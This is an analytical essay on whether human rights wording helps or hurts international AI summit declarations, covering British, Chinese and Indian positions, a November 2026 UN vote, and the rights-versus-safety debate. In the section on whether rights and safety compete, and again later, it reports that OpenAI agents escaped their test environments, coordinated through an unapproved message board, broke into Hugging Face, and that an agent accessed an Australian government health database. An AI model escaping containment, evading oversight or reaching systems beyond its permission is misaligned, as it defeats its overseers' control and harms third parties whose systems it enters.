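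The UK's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration makes the official explanation for its refusal in Paris harder to accept. The New Delhi text contains no plan for global governance, and its treatment of security is limited to a statement that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. By the standard the government applied in Paris, the UK should have refused this text too. British and American decisions have now matched on every declaration in the series, which is consistent with the critics' suspicion but doesn't prove it. Ministers may also have seen little to lose in endorsing a text that required almost nothing of them.

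The UK is trying to write a text of its own under Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, to be reached while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and said its core principle was that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have grounds for confidence that AI serves purposes such as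 science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention human rights, but its middle two guardrails come close to the incident reports and verification that Volker Türk had asked for in September. It has no equivalent of his third measure, mandatory human rights due diligence. A developer could satisfy the guardrails by reporting that a model had evaded its operators' control, but a benefits office that wrongly cut off claimants using a system that stayed under its control might have nothing to report.

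The organisations that wrote to Rishi Sunak before Bletchley could send Burnham much the same letter. But the Compact is still a proposal, and negotiators could define a reportable "incident" to include serious violations of rights. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs both the United States and China as partners. Burnham's statement that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future would be awkward to raise with Beijing, and a demand for human rights due diligence might be too.

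### China

Xi Jinping announced China's own principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme of Chinese investment abroad. Under the initiative, every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or social system. AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty of other countries and obey their laws when providing AI to them, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs or social order. The initiative also opposes exclusive groups of countries and technological monopolies that hold others back, an evident reference to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

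Like a rights-based text, the initiative asks developers to put people first, protect privacy and avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender. But it requires them to respect the "rights and interests" of humanity, a looser term than those used in human rights law. It provides no route for a person to complain about a government, and the equal rights it sets out are largely those of states.

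In July 2025 China followed with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at a conference in Shanghai where Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The plan again lists respect for sovereignty among its principles, gives the UN a leading role, and offers developing countries help with computing infrastructure and training. Unlike the Trump administration, the Chinese government therefore wants a form of global governance in which every state has a voice and none can use the rules to judge another's political system.

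China has long treated subsistence and development as the primary human rights, held that each country should realise rights according to its own conditions, and regarded much foreign criticism as interference. Its diplomats can therefore accept the words "human rights" and interpret them according to this doctrine. The Bletchley declaration used the words but created no institution to interpret them, and the governments accepted that countries could classify AI risks according to national circumstances. The Paris text emphasised digital divides and international cooperation, both Chinese themes. France and India, the co-hosts, secured China's signature in Paris but not Britain's or the United States' (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Signing required little of China and let it appear more cooperative than the United States.

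China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' statement, which has the firmest reference to human rights law in the series. Human rights may not have been the reason, since the statement also dealt with thresholds for dangerous models and Beijing gave no public explanation. China did endorse the New Delhi text, although it was "all but absent" from the summit, according to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

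Rights advocates first point to the conduct of Chinese authorities. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, a region with many Uyghurs and other Muslims, and found that it was part of a system that flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using unusual amounts of electricity or avoiding their neighbours. Respect for national laws offers no protection when the state itself runs the surveillance. Advocates also argue that, legally, the principle of non-interference does not stop states from raising human rights abroad. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, governments including China's agreed by consensus that the protection of all human rights is a legitimate concern of the international community. This answers the doctrine quite well, but it gives no one the means to make Beijing change its conduct.

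### India and other developing countries

The Indian argument starts from the fact that a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models and own most of the computing power. Other countries depend on what those companies choose to sell and which languages they choose to support. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that this concentration leaves the rest of the world with little leverage over any global conversation. On this view, a country that cannot build, adapt or even afford AI gains little from principles about how others should use it. It first needs computing power, skilled people and connectivity, and can then claim a real say in the rules.

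India made that argument the theme of its summit. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments open with the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and call robust digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity "prerequisites" for using AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that the world had accepted the goal of "democratising" AI resources so that they reach everyone in society, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Many other governments share the worry behind India's argument. Brookings describes a widespread fear in developing countries that economic and regulatory barriers, or systems that do not fit their needs, will shut them out.

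Even some people who work on AI's harms liked the change of emphasis. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used India's motto. She welcomed the idea that happiness and welfare are serious subjects for AI policy.

India agrees with Washington about spreading AI quickly, but not about global rules. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, which Trump boycotted, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a Global Compact on AI. According to the Deccan Herald, he said that systems that affect "human life, security, or public trust must be responsible and auditable" and that responsibility for decisions must stay with people. India has not always left human rights out. The leaders' declaration from the G20 summit it hosted in New Delhi in September 2023 listed the protection of human rights first among the matters that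 responsible AI must address. The Indian government could therefore have proposed similar wording for its 2026 AI summit without contradicting anything it had already accepted.

Advocates agree that countries need access to AI, but they think human rights should come first. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) argues that human rights must be "the starting point of AI governance", not a later addition. Their legal argument is that development is already a human right. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it as one in 1986, with only the United States voting against. The declaration entitles people to take part in development as well as benefit from it, and in Vienna in 1993 governments agreed that a lack of development does not justify cutting back other rights. A poor country can therefore invoke human rights to demand a fairer share of computing power,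 but its citizens can also invoke them against their own government.

Telangana's automated welfare system shows why the order matters, because the people it excluded lost the support that development is supposed to provide. IHRB argues more generally that the summit never examined AI "as a system of power that redistributes risks and benefits across society". Perrigo reported that Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, was still waiting for a discussion of job losses, to which India's large technology workforce may be especially exposed. The Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2026) found that the hosts had left justice and rights to civil society organisations, which had little room in the official programme.

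These replies are convincing on principle, but a human rights clause would not provide data centres. The New Delhi declaration does not provide them either, since it commits nobody to supply money, chips or training places. It gives India's priorities more space than human rights but hardly more commitment. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) makes the same criticism about enforcement and calls on governments in Geneva to decide, with labour and human rights groups involved, whether global norms will be voluntary, binding or a mixture.

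Some developing countries have pursued both equitable access to AI and respect for human rights. Bangladesh and its partners did so in the Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026, and the American-led resolution of 2024 had already combined the two. Brazil is the largest country to pursue both. In December 2024 its Senate passed an AI bill that would let people demand an explanation of automated decisions, contest them and ask for human review. The following July, Brazil hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and India, whose leaders called for AI governance centered on the UN, with access and training for developing countries. Yet despite supporting rights legislation at home, Brazil endorsed the New Delhi text without insisting on rights language.

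## Does rights language cost support, crowd out safety or change conduct?

### What the endorsements can show

The United States and the UK refused to endorse the Paris text, which referred to AI that is "human rights based". A year later they endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not mention human rights. Those decisions are the starting point for the argument that rights wording reduces support. If it is right, the loss is serious, because most of the leading frontier developers are American.

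The other endorsements count against this reading. The United States, the UK and China all endorsed the Bletchley declaration, which mentions human rights three times, and China later endorsed the stronger wording in Paris. The United States and the UK refused to endorse the Paris text, but neither publicly gave human rights as its reason.

There are also too few cases to settle the matter. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, so the Trump administration has decided on only two, Paris and New Delhi. Those two texts had different hosts and themes, and they differed on multilateralism, diversity and the environment as well as on human rights. Any of these differences could explain why Washington refused one and endorsed the other. Britain's Labour government, in office since July 2024, has also decided on only those two texts. China has had the same leadership throughout,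 and its choices show no clear pattern. It endorsed two texts with rights wording and one without, and did not join the Seoul ministers' statement.

The number of endorsing countries rose from 28 at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi. Part of the increase is because Britain deliberately invited few countries to its summit. But about 100 countries took part in Paris and many did not endorse the declaration, so the New Delhi text was probably easier to accept, though it was easier in every respect because it required almost nothing on any subject.

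The endorsements are more informative about governments that favor rights wording. The EU and Brazil endorsed the New Delhi text anyway, so India lost neither by leaving human rights out. A host who expects these governments to sign regardless has little reason to bargain on their behalf.

A proper test of whether rights language costs support would change only the sentence on human rights and keep the rest of the text constant. The UN General Assembly comes close when a member asks for a separate vote on a single paragraph. Summit hosts negotiate in private and publish only the final text, so outsiders can't tell which words a government resisted.

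### The UN vote of November 2026

A recent UN vote suggests that governments are divided mainly over who makes the rules. On 25 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would have governments recognize the UN as a forum for discussing civilian uses of AI in development. The vote count comes from the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", summarized in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

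Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, yet it contains firm rights language. The Russian newspaper Kommersant quotes a clause requiring that human rights and fundamental freedoms be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Fifty-seven governments opposed the draft, though none had opposed the American-led resolution of March 2024, which contains almost the same rights wording. The General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote after Russia, China and Cuba helped to negotiate it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Resolution on AI gets UN's full agreement*.

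None of the objections EconoTimes reports was about human rights. The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. The UK said the vote proved a lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the sponsors wanted to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Switzerland, the next summit host, also voted no. On the other side, Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in setting the rules for AI.

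The vote is imperfect evidence because many Western governments are reluctant to support anything Russia introduces, and the committee put 12 of its 13 texts that day to a recorded vote, including one on sand and dust storms. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Still, the vote shows that governments that normally insist on rights language will reject a text containing it when they dislike the sponsor or the process.

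The United States has raised the same objection, to global governance, on quite different subjects. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, because it saw the second as a step toward "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In September 2026, at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Deleting human rights from a summit text would not meet this objection if the text still gave an international body some authority.

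There is also evidence that rights language could cost support. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the statements that delegations submitted to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. The article concludes that the need for a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions". The statements certainly differ in emphasis, but leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence that a government would refuse to sign a text that includes them. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, although Japan had signed the Framework Convention the year before.

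### Whether rights and safety compete

Frontier safety advocates worry less that rights language will cost signatures than that it will draw attention away from safety. Governments have held four AI summits in 27 months, and another 16 months will pass between New Delhi and Geneva. Leaders meet for a day or two, and their officials can settle only a few difficult points beforehand. These advocates think governments should spend that time on harms that nobody can undo. A court can order a state to repay a family whose benefits an algorithm wrongly stopped, but it can do nothing useful after terrorists have released a pathogen designed with a model's help or developers have permanently lost control of a system.

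The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, defends the principle that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The paper was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Advocates can add that human rights already have treaties, courts and a UN council, whereas governments had no regular international forum for frontier risk before Bletchley. They also expect rivals to agree more easily on a narrow agenda, since the United States and China can agree that neither wants an AI system nobody can shut down even if they disagree about free speech.

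Events in 2026 strengthened the first part of this case by showing that loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical, though the incidents were far from catastrophic. According to the Center on International Cooperation, autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unapproved message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

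The evidence for the claim about rivals is mixed. The same article mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, the sort of agreement safety advocates hope for. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports that neither country joined the 21 governments that called that month for stronger international oversight of the most powerful systems. A text about safety can therefore lose the same signatures as a text about rights.

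Rights advocates reply that present harms are certain, and that the people who suffer them are usually poorer and less influential than those who warn of extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy groups in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Rights advocates also see summits as one of the few occasions when governments that run abusive systems have to discuss AI in public.

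They also argue that talk of safety serves large companies. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, welcomed the Paris summit's move away from existential threats and observed that demands for safety regulation often come from big firms that would benefit from rules that keep new competitors out. JD Vance had made the same point in Paris, but used it to argue for less regulation. This is a good reason to examine who would bear the cost of a proposed rule, but it does not show that the risks are unreal. The argument also applies poorly to the summits' own safety measures, because the commitments made in Seoul applied to the largest developers and placed no burden on small competitors.

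#### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

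The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Only the second experiment hinted that the headlines distracted people from these harms. Participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result, and participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

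This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about biased algorithms, but it is much weaker evidence about summits. Participants could give every risk a high score, while a diplomat may have to give up one paragraph to win another. Participants also answered straight after a single exposure, whereas negotiators work for months under instructions from their capitals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

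The summit declarations give only weak support to the idea that human rights and frontier safety displace each other. Governments covered both at Bletchley and Seoul, then dropped both in the most recent declaration, from New Delhi, in favor of growth, access and national sovereignty.

Crowding out is easier to see inside an institution than in public concern, because an institution's budget and staff are limited. Amnesty staff had asked for the UK's AI Safety Institute to measure models' effects on human rights. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

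#### Proposals that join the two

Some proposals try to serve both safety and human rights. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which scientists and former political leaders launched in September 2025, lists engineered pandemics and loss of human control alongside mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. As of early December, they had not. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Juan Manuel Santos and Gro Harlem Brundtland, want governments to broaden the meaning of AI safety to cover AI's social, political and economic effects.

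The red lines approach seems more useful for a summit. If "safety" covers every social effect of AI, safety advocates lose the narrow agenda they value, and rights advocates win only a change of wording that obliges no one to act. A short list of prohibitions can include both mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, and governments can check compliance with each. But China might accept the ban on uncontrolled copying and refuse the one on surveillance, and negotiators would then have to decide whether to split the list. Compulsory incident reports and independent tests, which Volker Türk and Andy Burnham both want in some form, would avoid some of this trouble because they could cover rights violations and loss of control without asking governments to rank them.

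### What followed from the words

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, a journalist asked Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, how seriously to take the declaration's wording on human rights when some signatories had poor records. Le Maire said it was "not the right place" to argue about the situation in each country, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. Asked about working with China given its record, he answered, "It depends if you want to be efficient or not." His remarks did not bind the other signatories, but France was to host a later summit, and he openly described a bargain that most participants seemed to accept, in which governments could endorse human rights together because none would examine another's conduct.

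The safety passages had more visible results. The UK and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea later set up their own. After ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on safety science, their institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Bletchley governments also supported a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi. The first full report covered bias and privacy as well as loss of control, so this safety project also addressed some rights issues.

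In Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would assess severe risks and when they would consider a risk intolerable. Most of the leading American developers published such frameworks, but several signatories missed the deadline and nobody could penalize them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely details of its safety tests. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments two years after the company signed.

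The rights passages led to nothing comparable. No summit has led to a body that examines AI's effects on human rights, a regular report on them or a set of company promises with a deadline. Human rights institutions have done a good deal outside the summits, but they would probably have done it without them. Governments were already negotiating the Framework Convention before the first summit, and the Human Rights Council has its own mandate.

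The Bletchley declaration did not cause Britain or the United States to create their AI safety institutes. Rishi Sunak announced the British institute a week before anyone endorsed the declaration, and the American one was part of a domestic program that President Biden had just ordered. The institutes therefore don't show that safety wording works and rights wording doesn't. The safety agenda had a host government that wanted results and paid for them, scientists ready to write a report, and the next summit as a deadline. No host has yet done the same for human rights. The safety agenda was also fragile without such a sponsor, as the missing thresholds in Paris showed.

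#### Evidence from human rights treaties

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared the records of 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had no better record than similar countries that had not, and sometimes had a worse one. Hathaway suggested that governments get credit for ratifying, which may relieve pressure on them to change where monitoring is weak. The results were somewhat better for full democracies, and Hathaway did not rule out slower benefits that the data could not capture.

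Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), using methods that accounted more fully for why governments ratify treaties. Simmons found that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. They put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers something to use in court and help citizens organize around a promise their government has made. The effects were small in firmly autocratic countries and greatest in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy, where people had both a reason to use the treaty and some freedom to do so.

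Hathaway's warning applies more strongly to summit declarations, which give governments the same credit but require even less of them and involve no monitoring. Simmons's findings apply only partly, because judges cannot enforce a declaration as judges in many countries can enforce a ratified treaty, and few citizens have heard of the summits. Campaigners can still quote a declaration against their government, which is easier if it contains a definite promise. Neither study gives reason to expect much change in China, whatever a declaration says.

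But non-binding texts can matter. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement on European security that included a promise to respect human rights. Soviet leaders mainly wanted its recognition of postwar borders. Within a year dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to document violations of the human rights promise, and others did the same elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Governments then met at follow-up conferences, beginning in Belgrade in 1977, where Western delegates raised the violations by name. The AI summits also bring governments together regularly, but none has required them to account for what they promised at the last one. Even with such reviews, the Helsinki process was slow and dangerous for dissidents. Soviet authorities imprisoned many of the Moscow group's members, and those still free disbanded it in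 1982.
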